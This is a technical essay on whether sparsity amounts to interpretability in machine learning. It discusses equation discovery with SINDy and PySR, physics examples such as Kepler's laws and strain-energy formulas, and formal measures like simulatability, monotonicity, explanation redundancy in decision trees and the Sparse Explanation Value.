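Model builders and their critics largely agree that interpretability involves more than sparsity. Builders who discuss what the term means, such as Billa and colleagues and Rudin and colleagues, say so, as do critics such as Freitas. Rudin and colleagues are probably right that most model creators would say the same if asked. Yet many of them measure only sparsity. A computer can count the leaves of thousands of trees in a moment, whereas testing whether people understand even a few of them takes time and volunteers. A builder can therefore sincerely believe that sparsity is one component among several and still publish a table that includes no others.

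Writers disagree about the concept of interpretability, mainly over what a person has to understand. Rudin holds that a model can be interpretable without showing what causes the outcome. Past crimes, for example, help to predict future crimes without causing them. In the physical sciences, Rowan and Doostan count a model as interpretable only if it connects to basic physical principles. Fürnkranz and colleagues also want users to find the model convincing. These writers could agree on every fact about a model, including its size, and still disagree about whether it is interpretable.

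The dispute about practice is easier to settle, because experiments can test whether people understand smaller models better. But Bibal and Frénay found almost no links between the researchers who measured model size and those who surveyed users. Those who measured size did not check their measures against users' answers, and those who surveyed users did not try to develop better measures from the answers. Such checks still seem to be rare. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability included a study with people.

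## Arguments from scientific equations

Equation discovery is a good test of the link between sparsity and interpretability because its results look like the equations in a physics textbook. Rowan and Doostan, who tabulated the 16 works described above, argue that a short equation can be uninterpretable and a long one interpretable. They rely mainly on four examples, which are easier to judge if one knows roughly how a computer arrives at an equation.

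### How a computer finds an equation

Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) introduced SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, in *Discovering governing equations from data*. It works as follows:

1. Record the state of a system at many moments, and measure or estimate how fast each variable is changing at each one.
2. Write down a library of candidate terms, such as 1, x, y, x², xy and sin x, and compute their values at every moment.
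3. Use least squares to express each rate of change as a weighted sum of all the terms.
4. Set every weight below a chosen cutoff to zero, refit with the remaining terms, and repeat until the weights settle.

One of their test cases is the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic behaviour:

- dx/dt = 10(y − x)
- dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
- dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

These equations have seven terms in total when multiplied out. A library containing a constant, the three variables, and all their squares and pairwise products has ten candidate terms for each equation, or 30 in total. SINDy therefore has to set 23 weights to zero and keep the right seven. A higher cutoff gives shorter but less accurate equations. Brunton and colleagues suggest plotting accuracy against the number of terms and looking for an "elbow" in the curve, where the two are well balanced.

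SINDy can only find terms that are in the library, so the analyst has to know something about the system beforehand. *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (2019), by Champion and colleagues, acknowledges that the choice of library typically reflects such knowledge. The library can also affect how sparse an equation appears. *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery* (2026) scores equations by their non-zero terms, as a measure of simplicity and, "hopefully", interpretability. An equation with three terms would look much sparser with a library of 50 terms than with that paper's example library of five, but it would be no easier to read.

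Symbolic regression can search for formulas without a fixed list of terms. PySR, a widely used program that Cranmer (2023) describes in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, stores each formula as a tree of variables, constants and operations. It starts with small random formulas, then repeatedly draws a few, usually picks the best, and copies it with a random change, such as replacing addition with multiplication. It can also swap branches between two formulas, and it occasionally simplifies the algebra and tunes the constants. At the end, it reports the most accurate formula found at each level of complexity.

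By default, PySR measures an expression's complexity by the number of nodes in its tree, but users can change this. Cranmer argues that the best definition of a "simple" expression is whichever one the user finds most interpretable. A dilogarithm, a special function used in particle physics, may look familiar to a particle physicist but very strange to someone who studies fluids. The user therefore decides what is interpretable and sets the complexity measure to match, whereas the usual approach is to judge a formula's interpretability by counting its parts.

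### The beam and the exam

In Rowan and Doostan's first example, which is a thought experiment, a researcher pushes on the free end of a beam and records how far it moves. Sparse regression on powers of the force F gives the displacement u as

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

Suppose λ₁ is 2 and λ₂ is 0.1. The displacement is then 7.5 at a force of 5 and peaks at 10 when the force is λ₁/(2λ₂) = 10. It falls back to 7.5 at a force of 15 and to zero at 20.

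An engineer will recognise the first term as the ordinary elastic response and the second as the beam getting stiffer when it bends a long way. The engineer also knows that pushing harder doesn't make a beam spring back, so the predicted fall in deflection beyond F = 10 must come from fitting a quadratic, and the engineer will not use the formula there.

Now let F be the hours a student spends studying for a test and u the student's score relative to the average. The equation has the same two terms and the same peak, at ten hours. But it is no longer clear what the terms represent, or whether the fall after ten hours is real. Students who study for 15 hours might be exhausted or have started out further behind, or the quadratic might be wrong outside the range of the data.

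The two models are equally sparse, and Rowan and Doostan conclude that sparsity does not guarantee interpretability. Freitas made a similar point by relabelling a tree's variables X1, X2 and X3, but Rowan and Doostan's is stronger because their new labels are everyday words. The reader of the exam model knows what every symbol means and lacks only a theory that connects them.

Like the weather model for odd and even days, the exam model is easy to follow, so it refutes the sufficiency claim only if interpretability includes knowing why the equation holds. On either view of interpretability, the example shows that readers can easily see what a short formula predicts outside the data, but can't tell from the formula alone whether to believe the prediction.

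The engineer could interpret the terms only because they were already familiar, so the engineer learned little that was new. Rowan and Doostan regard this kind of work as estimating how much of each known effect is present, which is useful but doesn't reveal new laws.

### An unfamiliar term and a long formula

The second example concerns a quantity c, such as the concentration of a pollutant in a river, that varies with position x and time t. Suppose that sparse regression finds

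∂c/∂t + λ₁ ∂c/∂x − λ₂ ∂²c/∂x² − λ₃c + λ₄ |∂c/∂x| c = 0

The first term is the rate at which the concentration changes at a given place. The λ₁ term describes the current carrying the pollutant along, the λ₂ term describes it spreading out, and the λ₃ term describes a reaction that produces or consumes it. These terms are all standard. The last term, which Rowan and Doostan label with a question mark, multiplies the concentration by the steepness of its slope. If λ₄ is positive, the pollutant disappears fastest where it is both concentrated and unevenly spread. The term is easy to compute, but no familiar process behaves this way.

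They compare this equation with a formula that Fuhg and colleagues obtained by training a sparse neural network on the behaviour of an elastic material:

Ψ = 0.398J + 3.095 log[(1 + e^(−1.356I₂))^1.314 × (e^(0.755I₁) + 1)^0.515 × (e^(0.135I₁ − 0.319I₂ − 0.329J) + 1)^1.874 + 1] − 6.686

Ψ is the strain energy density, the energy a deformed material stores per unit volume. J is the ratio of the material's deformed volume to its original volume, and I₁ and I₂ are other standard measures of deformation. The formula has 11 fitted constants, and Fuhg and colleagues called it interpretable because it fits on one line.

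Rowan and Doostan agree that the strain energy formula is interpretable, but for a different reason. Engineers know what strain energy is and how it fits into the theory of solids, so the meaning of the formula is clear however odd it looks. They say this would still be true if the formula were a neural network with no sparsity. They count the pollutant equation as not interpretable, though it is much simpler, because nobody knows where its last term comes from.

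Rowan and Doostan reject the objection that the term is unfamiliar because it isn't physical, and that a sensible analyst would throw it out. They reply that an analyst who discards whatever looks unfamiliar can never discover anything. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that the equation as a whole is uninterpretable. A reader who understands all but one of its terms understands a good deal about the river and knows which term to investigate. Sparsity confines the unexplained effect to that term, whereas a dense network fitted to the same data would spread it over thousands of weights.

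### Kepler before Newton

The other two examples come from the history of physics. The gas laws are short, and scientists used them for decades before anyone could explain them by the motion of molecules. Kepler's third law, which is even shorter, states that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun (strictly, half the long axis of its orbit). Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as Earth, and 5.2³ is about 141, so its year should last √141, or about 11.9, Earth years, which matches its observed period.

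Kepler could make this calculation but had no idea why it worked. Newton's theory supplied the reason. For a circular orbit of radius r and period T, the sun's gravity must equal the force needed to keep the planet moving in a circle:

GMm/r² = 4π²mr/T², and therefore T² = (4π²/GM) r³

Here m is the planet's mass, M is the sun's and G is the gravitational constant. The derivation explains the cube and the square, and shows that the constant of proportionality depends on the mass of the central body. Jupiter's moons therefore obey the same law with a different constant. Rowan and Doostan conclude that Kepler's laws were not interpretable until Newton derived them, even though the laws had not changed.

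They find it ironic that papers on equation discovery keep citing Kepler as the example to follow. The criticism is fair to Cranmer, who presents symbolic regression as automating what Kepler did by hand. It is less fair to the first SINDy paper, in which Brunton and colleagues compare Kepler unfavourably with Newton. They write that Kepler's model did not explain what produces the orbits or how planets would respond to a disturbance, and that nobody could have landed a spacecraft on the moon with it. Brunton and colleagues hoped that SINDy would find equations like Newton's. But SINDy selects equations by their accuracy and number of terms, and neither criterion separates equations that explain motion, as Newton's do, from equations that only describe it, as Kepler's do.

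### A definition based on physical principles

Rowan and Doostan propose that a learned model in the physical sciences is interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it serves as an empirical component of a model that they can derive in this way. The equation for a pollutant that only drifts and spreads is an example of the first case, because it follows from the conservation of mass. Strain energy is an example of the second. The equations of motion for a solid come from basic principles, but they do not specify the relation between deformation and energy, which researchers have to determine by measuring each material.

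What counts as basic depends on the field. An engineer can take thermodynamics as given, while a statistical physicist derives it from more basic principles. For most work in scientific machine learning, the suggested basic principles are the conservation of mass, momentum and energy.

Sparsity doesn't appear in this definition, which has some surprising consequences:

- A dense neural network can be interpretable. If it takes in a deformation and returns a strain energy for use in the equations of motion, it fills a recognised gap. A network that maps the load on a bridge straight to its final shape does not qualify, although it predicts an equally familiar quantity.
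- A newly discovered basic principle cannot be interpretable, because there is nothing more basic from which to derive it. Rowan and Doostan accept this, and conclude that interpretable equation discovery is limited to what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science, in which researchers solve problems within an accepted framework.
- A model can become interpretable without changing, as Kepler's laws did.

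They still think sparse methods are worth using, because a sparse model might be interpreted later. If nobody yet knew about drift and diffusion, one research group might describe the pollutant with a three-term equation and another with a deep network. Neither model would be interpretable, but a physicist might one day derive the three-term equation, whereas there is little hope of ever deriving that particular network. They doubt that sparsity is as valuable for empirical components such as strain energy, which nobody expects to derive.

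Research on materials gives some reason to question that last point. Kadereit, Klein and colleagues (2026) report in *Structured sparsification of hyperelastic physics-augmented neural networks* that researchers have used sparsity to learn about a material, for example by identifying its symmetry. If a penalty removes every input that depends on direction and the model still fits, the material probably behaves the same way in all directions. Kadereit and colleagues also support one part of Rowan and Doostan's case. They report that large networks resist overfitting when suitable mechanical conditions are built in, so having many parameters need not worsen a model's predictions on new data.

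### Knowing what a number stands for

Knowing what a quantity stands for seems to be different from understanding the function that computes it, but the strain-energy example depends on treating them as the same. An engineer can know exactly what strain energy is without being able to say how much more of it a material will store when I₁ increases. Rowan and Doostan concede that nobody can interpret the long formula by inspection.

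For an undeformed block, I₁ and I₂ are both 3 and J is 1, and the formula gives an energy of about −0.005, close to the correct value of zero. A careful reader can also tell from the signs of the exponents that the energy rises with I₁ and falls with I₂ when the other inputs stay fixed. But whether it rises or falls with J depends on the values of all three inputs, so the reader has to calculate it.

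An older formula for the same quantity, the Mooney–Rivlin model, is much easier to read. For a material that keeps its volume, it reduces to

Ψ = C₁(I₁ − 3) + C₂(I₂ − 3)

Raising I₁ by 1 adds C₁ to the energy, whatever the value of I₂. Both formulas are empirical components of the same theory, so they are equally interpretable under Rowan and Doostan's definition. Unlike the comparison of the beam and the exam, which kept the formula and changed its connection to theory, this one changes only the formula, and one version is plainly easier to understand.

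*Sparse Constitutive Neural Networks for Hyperelasticity* (Geisler, Jailin and Baranger, 2026) argues that even networks that respect the physics may not reveal which measures of deformation interact or which dominate the strain energy. Knowing what the output stands for is therefore not enough. The paper also warns that setting most of a network's parameters to zero does not necessarily help. Its own network writes the energy as a sum of products of functions, and penalises the number of active functions. Because each function takes one input, an engineer can plot it separately and compare it with familiar models. The penalty reduces the number of functions a person has to look at, which matters more to a reader than the number of weights.

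Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) agree with Rowan and Doostan that a physical role can make a complex model understandable. In *Explainable AI*, they generally defend simple models, but they allow that a model of any internal complexity is explainable if its purpose is tightly limited to a well-defined physical concept. This is reasonable as an account of what the model is for. A user who knows that a network returns an energy can check that the output is never negative and is zero at rest, but those checks don't show how the network computes it.

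The other half of the definition, derivation from principles, faces an old objection from the philosophy of science. Rowan and Doostan compare their view to Carl Hempel's, on which science explains a fact by deducing it from more general laws. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) recount the standard counterexample in *From Observation to Insight*. When the sun is at 45 degrees, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. One can deduce either length from the other, but while the pole's height explains the shadow's length, the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. A learned model that computed heights from shadows would satisfy Rowan and Doostan's definition without explaining why the poles have the heights they do. The definition does not currently require the derivation to run from causes to effects, but they could fix this by adding that requirement.

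### Structure and scientific content

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) use two terms where Rowan and Doostan use one. Their review, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, published in June 2026, defines interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and explainability as the ability to connect that understanding to existing knowledge in the field.

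In their scheme, a model's interpretability does not depend on whether the model is true or where it comes from. Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant were 1 instead of 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹, because its form would be the same. They liken interpretability to description length, which is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the model. This scheme is much closer to sparsity than Rowan and Doostan's definition is, but not quite the same, because it also requires that people have access to the model and its documentation.

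Gambhir and colleagues take their main example of a model that is interpretable without being fully explainable from astronomy. Researchers use a short formula, fitted to simulations, to describe how the density of a dark matter halo falls with distance from its centre. They know what each parameter does to the curve, but can't explain why the curve has that shape. Conversely, a sufficiently detailed calculation in particle physics may follow from accepted theory but involve integrals that are almost impossible to work through. Gambhir and colleagues hold that such a model is explainable only because physicists can understand some of its behaviour, and that a model nobody could interpret at all could not be explained either.

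The table applies both schemes to the examples in this section. Some entries are extrapolations, since neither pair of definitions explicitly covers every case.

| Model | Interpretable for Rowan and Doostan? | Interpretable for Gambhir and colleagues? | Explainable for Gambhir and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam equation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same equation for exam scores | No | Yes | No |
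| Pollutant equation with the unfamiliar term | No | Yes | Except for that term |
| One-line strain-energy formula | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Dense strain-energy network | Yes | Barely | As far as its behaviour is understood |
| Kepler's laws before Newton | No | Yes | No |
| Kepler's laws after Newton | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newton's law of gravity, taken as basic | No | Yes | Yes |

The first and last columns nearly match, so much of the disagreement is about words. Rowan and Doostan use "interpretability" for roughly what Gambhir and colleagues call "explainability". They disagree more substantially about the dense network, which Rowan and Doostan accept because of its role alone, while Gambhir and colleagues first want some understanding of how it behaves. Two words are also more convenient than one, because it is hard to say that Kepler understood his formula but not the reason for it if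 the only description available is "not interpretable".

Gambhir and colleagues give a case much like the pollutant equation. Suppose that symbolic regression on gravitational data returns a potential energy of −GMm/r + α/r³, where Newton's theory has only the first term. A physicist of Newton's time could blame the method's measure of simplicity, lose trust in the model, or suspect that Newton's theory is incomplete. General relativity adds a term of this form to the equation for a planet's orbit. The physicist would face this choice only because the formula was short enough for the extra term to stand out.

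Description length also has counterexamples. Starting from 7, the rule "multiply by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16" gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and so on. Larger versions of this rule serve as random-number generators. They still fit on one line, and anyone can carry out a single step, but few people could describe the resulting sequence just by looking at the rule. So a short description does not guarantee that a person can anticipate what a model will do, even if interpretability is purely a matter of structure.

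### What short equations are good for

The strongest practical defence of short equations is that scientists can do more with them. *AutoSINDy* (2026) points out that with four or six operations in an equation, an analyst can find the states in which a system will stay at rest and test by hand whether they are stable. This is hopeless with the 274-operation version of a standard test system, the Van der Pol oscillator, even if that version's predictions are acceptable. The true equation is

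acceleration = μ(1 − x²) × velocity − x

where μ is a positive constant. Setting the velocity and acceleration to zero leaves x = 0 as the only resting state. Near it, x² is tiny, so the first term pushes in the direction of motion and small swings grow. When x is beyond 1 or −1, the same term opposes the motion. The system therefore settles into a steady oscillation instead of stopping or flying apart. This reasoning uses only the form of the equation, and works equally well for an electrical circuit or a heartbeat. It is real understanding that Rowan and Doostan's definition leaves out, because it doesn't depend on deriving the equation from anything.

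Posner and colleagues make a more ambitious claim. Many different equations can fit the same data, and methods as different as SINDy and symbolic regression choose between them by preferring simpler ones. They conclude that parsimony is a requirement for finding explanations, and not just a statistical device to prevent overfitting. The beam shows both why some such preference is needed and how it can go wrong. For forces up to 2, these two formulas agree to within 1%:

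- u = F(2 − 0.1F)
- u = 20(1 − e^(−0.1F))

At a force of 20, the first formula predicts no displacement and the second predicts 17.3. The second is physically more sensible, since the beam keeps bending as the force increases, but by less and less. However, the first has seven nodes and the second has eight, so a search that preferred fewer nodes would choose the wrong one. Some preference is unavoidable when the data don't distinguish between formulas, but the shortest formula isn't guaranteed to be the best explanation.

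Posner and colleagues describe a good explanation as the smallest collection of reusable mechanisms that accounts for the largest collection of observations. This is the parsimony they most want, and it does not require short formulas. Newton's theory is parsimonious in this sense because the same few laws cover planets, moons and falling apples, even though the equations for a particular system of planets may be long. Rowan and Doostan also value explaining many phenomena with few principles, and they object that a short equation need not be connected to any, so the two papers are closer than they first appear. Both also leave open how far such simplicity extends, and Rowan and Doostan note that some complex systems resist reduction to a few principles.

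Vinuesa and colleagues argue that a complicated system can be explained simply even if it has many parts, provided that each part is simple and the parts fit together in an orderly way. People understand how to assemble an aircraft as a long sequence of steps, each easy to explain. Galileo's account of falling bodies ignored air resistance, but because it isolated one mechanism, later scientists could add others to it.

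The record of discovery so far is mixed. Vinuesa and colleagues credit sparse regression with entirely new models of turbulence, plasmas and other systems. Posner and colleagues write that the successes are mostly rediscoveries of known equations in isolated systems, and that someone must first supply the right variables. One case from oceanography falls between the two. Ocean simulations are too coarse to include small eddies, so they need a formula for the eddies' effect on larger currents, and Zanna and Bolton used machine learning to find one in 2020. *A stable implementation of a data-driven scale-aware mesoscale parameterization* (2023) notes that their formula closely matches an existing one, the nonlinear gradient model, but lacks the terms that depend explicitly on how far the flow spreads out or converges horizontally. In limited tests, those terms made the simulations unstable.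 Researchers could compare the two formulas term by term because the learned one was short. Rowan and Doostan hope sparsity will allow this kind of later connection to theory.

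## Formal measures of properties other than size

The Mooney–Rivlin formula and the one-line neural-network formula play the same role in physics, but one is much easier to read. The difference must come from their form, and length is only one aspect of form. Researchers have described several other properties that affect how well people can understand a model and have found ways to calculate some of them.

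### Following the whole calculation, or understanding the parts

Lipton (2016) defined two of the best-known interpretability properties, simulatability and decomposability, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A model is simulatable if a person can use its inputs and parameters to work through every calculation needed for a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A decision tree is decomposable if, for example, every node is as easy to describe as "all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150".

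Simulatability depends on size, which for a decision tree can mean either the whole tree or the path followed for one prediction. A tree with ten yes-or-no questions on every path has 1,024 leaves, too many to keep in mind, but a person can use it to make a prediction by answering only ten questions. A linear model with 1,024 terms uses all of them for every prediction. Lipton therefore suggests two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. The second is enough for a nurse applying the tree to one patient, but an auditor checking how the tree treats all patients needs the first.

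Lipton leaves what counts as "reasonable" time to the reader's judgement, but argues that human cognition is so limited that the ambiguity can span only several orders of magnitude. On this view, no type of model is inherently interpretable, and a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Murdoch and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires that a person be able to simulate and reason about the model's entire decision process for any input. Their example is a list of seven rules for predicting strokes, learned from the records of 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat. The first rule assigns a 58.9% risk of stroke within a year to patients over 60 who are paralysed on one side. If none of the first five rules apply, the risk is 4.6% for patients aged 70 or younger and 8.7% for older patients. Murdoch and colleagues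 say that a model can generally meet this standard only if it has few features and the underlying relationship is simple, so simulatability in their sense nearly always requires sparsity.

Murdoch and colleagues call a model modular if people can interpret a meaningful portion of it independently of the rest. They describe a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia using 46 features of 14,199 patients. It adds up values from a separate curve for each feature and a heatmap for each pair of features that it combines. Researchers who looked at the part for asthma found that the model gave asthmatic patients a lower risk of dying. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthmatic patients in the data had received aggressive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given asthmatic patients lower priority. The researchers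 could find this error without understanding how the model used the other 45 features.

A model can also be made of sub-models, like the separate credit models that Rudin and colleagues describe. Instead of using a linear model with 20 inputs, a lender could sort the inputs into five groups of four, compute a score for each group, and combine the five scores. The new model is less sparse because it has 25 weights instead of 20. But a loan officer never has to consider more than five numbers at once, and can discuss the meaning of each score with the applicant.

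All of this assumes that the inputs mean something to the reader. Lipton points out that decomposability rules out models with anonymous or highly engineered features, even if they have few features. But good feature engineering can also make a model more interpretable. Murdoch and colleagues describe a project to detect clouds in satellite images of the Arctic, where clouds look much like ice. After exploring the data and talking to climate scientists, the researchers designed three features that were enough for a simple and accurate model. Counting these inputs leaves out the formulas used to compute them, even though part of the cloud detection happens in those formulas.

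### Stability

Even a model with meaningful parts can mislead if those parts depend on arbitrary choices. In Lipton's example, the association between flu and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on which other inputs the model includes. In an invented population, 800 of 1,000 old people and 200 of 1,000 young people are vaccinated, and vaccination cuts the risk of flu from 20% to 10% for the old and from 4% to 2% for the young. A model that includes age would associate vaccination with less flu, but a model without age would associate it with more, because 8.4% of all vaccinated people get flu and only 7.2% of unvaccinated people do.

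| | Old people with flu | Young people with flu | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 vaccinated | 80 of 800 | 4 of 200 | 84 |
| 1,000 unvaccinated | 40 of 200 | 32 of 800 | 72 |

A model whose only input is vaccination will associate vaccination with a higher risk of flu. Adding age as an input reverses the sign of the association. Here the sparser model is more misleading, although it is perfectly simulatable.

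Murdoch and colleagues extend their warning about unstable coefficients to every part of a model. They argue that an analyst should interpret a part only if it remains stable under reasonable changes to the modelling choices as well as to the data. They cite the lawsuit over Harvard admissions, in which an initial analysis by the university gave being Asian a highly significant coefficient of −0.418. An expert report supporting Harvard later found no significant effect after accounting for certain other variables.

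One can object that stability isn't part of interpretability. *ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) separates understanding a model from understanding the world with it, and puts sensitivity to the choice of variables in the second category. Someone can know exactly how the one-input flu model behaves and still be wrong about vaccines. The same dispute arises over police funding and crime. Whichever side is right, an analyst can't measure stability from a single fitted model, because it depends on what happens when the model is fitted again.

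### Why people can understand lines, trees and curves

Räz asks what makes the standard examples of interpretable models easy to understand. In Räz's view, people understand a model to the extent that they can grasp the function it computes, for instance by seeing how changes to the inputs affect the output or by picturing the function's overall shape.

A linear model is easy to grasp because a given change in a feature always has the same effect on the output. If one more year of age adds 3 points to one patient's score, it adds 3 points to every patient's score, whatever their age or other characteristics. A person who has learned the effect of each feature for one patient therefore knows it for all patients.

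None of this is true of decision trees. A tree divides the possible cases into regions and gives every case in a region the same prediction. Knowing the prediction for smokers over 60 does not help someone work out the prediction for non-smokers under 40. People understand a tree because they can describe each region with a few conditions and can see from the diagram how the regions fit together.

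Räz looks for a mathematical property that both types share and finds almost none. Small trees are generally not linear, smooth, continuous or monotone. Only constant functions, which give the same prediction for every input, belong to both families. Räz concludes that there are two paradigms of interpretability.

Generalized additive models belong mostly to the linear paradigm. They allow curves instead of straight lines but are still additive, so the effect of changing one input does not depend on the values of the others. A reader can therefore plot the curve for one input, such as age, and study it alone. If two inputs interact, the reader needs a surface instead of a curve, and an interaction among three or more has no simple picture.

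From these cases Räz extracts four things that make a model harder to understand:

- more input variables
- a larger model
- more complicated curves for single variables
- more complex interactions between variables

The first two are about size, and the other two are about shape. Räz argues that no single score can combine all four because people can trade one for another. A small tree may involve interactions among many variables, but people can still understand it because the interactions are just sequences of yes-or-no questions.

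Even the size of a model may not be a single quantity. Räz discusses multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), a method that builds a function out of bent lines. Its measure of simplicity adds a penalty for using many variables, as in a linear model, to a penalty for making many splits, as in a tree. There is no theoretical reason to prefer one weighting of these penalties to another.

### Features, interactions and changes of direction

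Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning*, turn some of these ideas into numbers. For a dataset with p features, they compute:

- the number of features that affect the prediction, divided by p
- the number of pairs of features that interact, divided by the number of possible pairs, p(p − 1)/2
- the number of non-monotone features, divided by p

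A feature is non-monotone if raising it sometimes increases the prediction and sometimes decreases it. With ten features, the three divisors are 10, 45 and 10. Lower scores are better.

Suppose that every feature ranges from 0 to 10, and compare two models that use the same four features out of ten:

- Model A: 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃ + x₄
- Model B: x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + (x₄ − 5)²

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
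|---|---|---|
| Features used | 4/10 = 0.4 | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| Interacting pairs | 0/45 = 0 | 3/45 ≈ 0.07 |
| Non-monotone features | 0/10 = 0 | 1/10 = 0.1 |

In Model B, the effect of x₂ depends on x₁ and x₃. Raising x₄ lowers the prediction until x₄ reaches 5, then raises it. The formula contains only two interacting pairs, but the table shows three because Schneider and colleagues assume that if x₁ interacts with x₂, and x₂ with x₃, then x₁ and x₃ interact as well. They assume this so that models with more complex interactions get a worse score.

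These models are equally interpretable by feature count alone, but Model A is more interpretable by the other two measures. A user can summarise Model A by saying that raising any of its four features always raises the prediction, whatever the values of the others. Schneider and colleagues have this kind of summary in mind when they argue that a model with low scores is much easier to interpret. They add that such a model can still be complex and need not be interpretable in itself.

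It is debatable how far these measures go beyond sparsity. Schneider and colleagues call all three sparsity. The first two count features and pairs of features, and the third, which concerns the direction of an effect, is also a count that should be low. However, none of them measures model size. The scores depend on how the prediction responds to the inputs, so a sum of 1,000 small trees can in principle score as well as Model A. That is an advantage if people will study the model through plots, but not if they have to calculate its predictions by hand.

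The third measure is also cruder in practice than in theory. It is hard to verify that a feature's effect on the prediction never changes direction, so Schneider and colleagues check only whether the training method was constrained to keep the effect monotone. A standard model trained without this constraint gets the worst possible score for the features it uses, even if its predictions rise steadily with all of them.

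### How long an explanation one case needs

A person affected by a decision may not care about the whole model. Freitas makes this point about trees with a disease example, in which a tree with six paths expresses roughly what three rules do. An invented example with the same counts shows how this can happen. A patient has the disease if any of these rules applies:

- IF the patient has a lesion, THEN disease.
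- IF the patient has a fever and a rash, THEN disease.
- IF the blood test is positive, THEN disease.

A tree that starts with the lesion needs six paths to make the same predictions:

| Path through the tree | Prediction | Conditions that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Disease | Lesion |
| No lesion, fever, rash | Disease | Fever, rash |
| No lesion, fever, no rash, positive test | Disease | Positive test |
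| No lesion, fever, no rash, negative test | No disease | No lesion, no rash, negative test |
| No lesion, no fever, positive test | Disease | Positive test |
| No lesion, no fever, negative test | No disease | No lesion, no fever, negative test |

The blood test appears in two places because a rule in a tree cannot be written once and applied to everyone. Of the 18 conditions across all the paths, 7 are unnecessary. A patient on the third path might think the fever contributed to the diagnosis, although the positive test alone determined it.

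Starting with the blood test would give a tree with five leaves. No tree for this disease can be smaller, since every tree has to test for four different facts. But a patient with a negative test and a lesion would still get a path with two conditions, only one of which matters.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that this problem can be arbitrarily bad, even in trees of the smallest possible size. Suppose that any one of ten symptoms is enough for a diagnosis. Whatever order a tree tests them in, a patient with only the last symptom follows a path with ten conditions, nine of which are irrelevant. Izza and colleagues also prove that trees without redundancy can represent only a very restricted class of functions.

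*No silver bullet* (2023) treats an explanation as a set of conditions that guarantees the prediction whatever the values of the other features, and that no longer does so if any condition is removed. It applies this definition to a decision tree for tic-tac-toe, adapted from a paper by Hu, Rudin and Seltzer on optimal sparse trees. One path in the tree tests five features, but two of them are enough because the prediction stays the same for all eight combinations of the other three.

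*No silver bullet* also measures redundancy in models trained on many public datasets. The share of redundant conditions ranges from zero in some cases to at least 80% in others. On the worst datasets, the average share reached about 60% for trees from one commercial tool, which were at most eight questions deep, and about 50% for lists of rules. A published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease has a path with 19 conditions, at least 10 of which are redundant.

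Rule lists are affected because the rule that applies is not a full explanation. In the disease example, a healthy patient matches none of the three rules, and to justify the prediction someone has to show why each one fails. Working out what would change a prediction can be harder still. *No silver bullet* proves that deciding whether any change to a case would alter a rule list's output is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every long list. This matters little for the seven stroke rules, which a person can try one by one.

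Izza and colleagues conclude that people should not regard decision trees as interpretable if interpretability means having succinct explanations. Their conclusion depends heavily on that definition. A path with redundant conditions still correctly describes how the tree reached its prediction, and it misleads only readers who assume that every condition was needed. A computer can also remove the redundant conditions in a fraction of a second. The proof is a stronger objection to the idea that a small model guarantees short explanations than to the idea that decision trees are interpretable.

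### The Sparse Explanation Value, step by step

The loan example from Sun and colleagues has three features, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to combine the applicant's profile with that of the reference applicant, who stands for typical low-risk people. The first row shows the applicant and the last row shows the reference:

| Housing | Loan | Education | Features changed | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | Over $10,000 | High school | 0 | High |
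| Mortgage | Over $10,000 | High school | 1 | High |
| Rent | $5,000–10,000 | High school | 1 | High |
| Rent | Over $10,000 | Bachelor's | 1 | High |
| Mortgage | $5,000–10,000 | High school | 2 | Low |
| Rent | $5,000–10,000 | Bachelor's | 2 | Low |
| Mortgage | Over $10,000 | Bachelor's | 2 | High |
| Mortgage | $5,000–10,000 | Bachelor's | 3 | Low |

The algorithm first tries every change to a single feature, then every pair, and stops as soon as the rating flips. Here, flipping the rating takes two changes, and two different pairs do it. A model with 20 features has more than a million combinations, but checking all the single changes and pairs takes only 210 predictions.

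Sun and colleagues also define a reverse version, which starts from the reference applicant and adds the real applicant's features until the risk becomes high. In the table this takes only one step, because asking for more than $10,000 is enough to make the reference applicant high-risk. The same decision therefore has a value of 1 when measured by what was enough to cause the rating, and 2 when measured by what it would take to reverse it.

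On a German credit dataset, Sun and colleagues tested four ordinary models, three of which used up to all 20 features. Reversing a high-risk rating took between 1.3 and 1.7 changes on average. They also trained models on US census data to predict income, and compared sparsity in the whole model with sparsity in its decisions, measured from the reference:

| Linear model | Coefficients equal to zero | Average changes needed |
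|---|---|---|
| Trained with an L1 penalty | 88% | 1.95 |
| Trained with a squared penalty | Almost none | 2.30 |
| Trained for sparse decisions | None | 1.00 |

The model with no zero coefficients has the sparsest decisions, so a model does not need to be sparse for its decisions to be.

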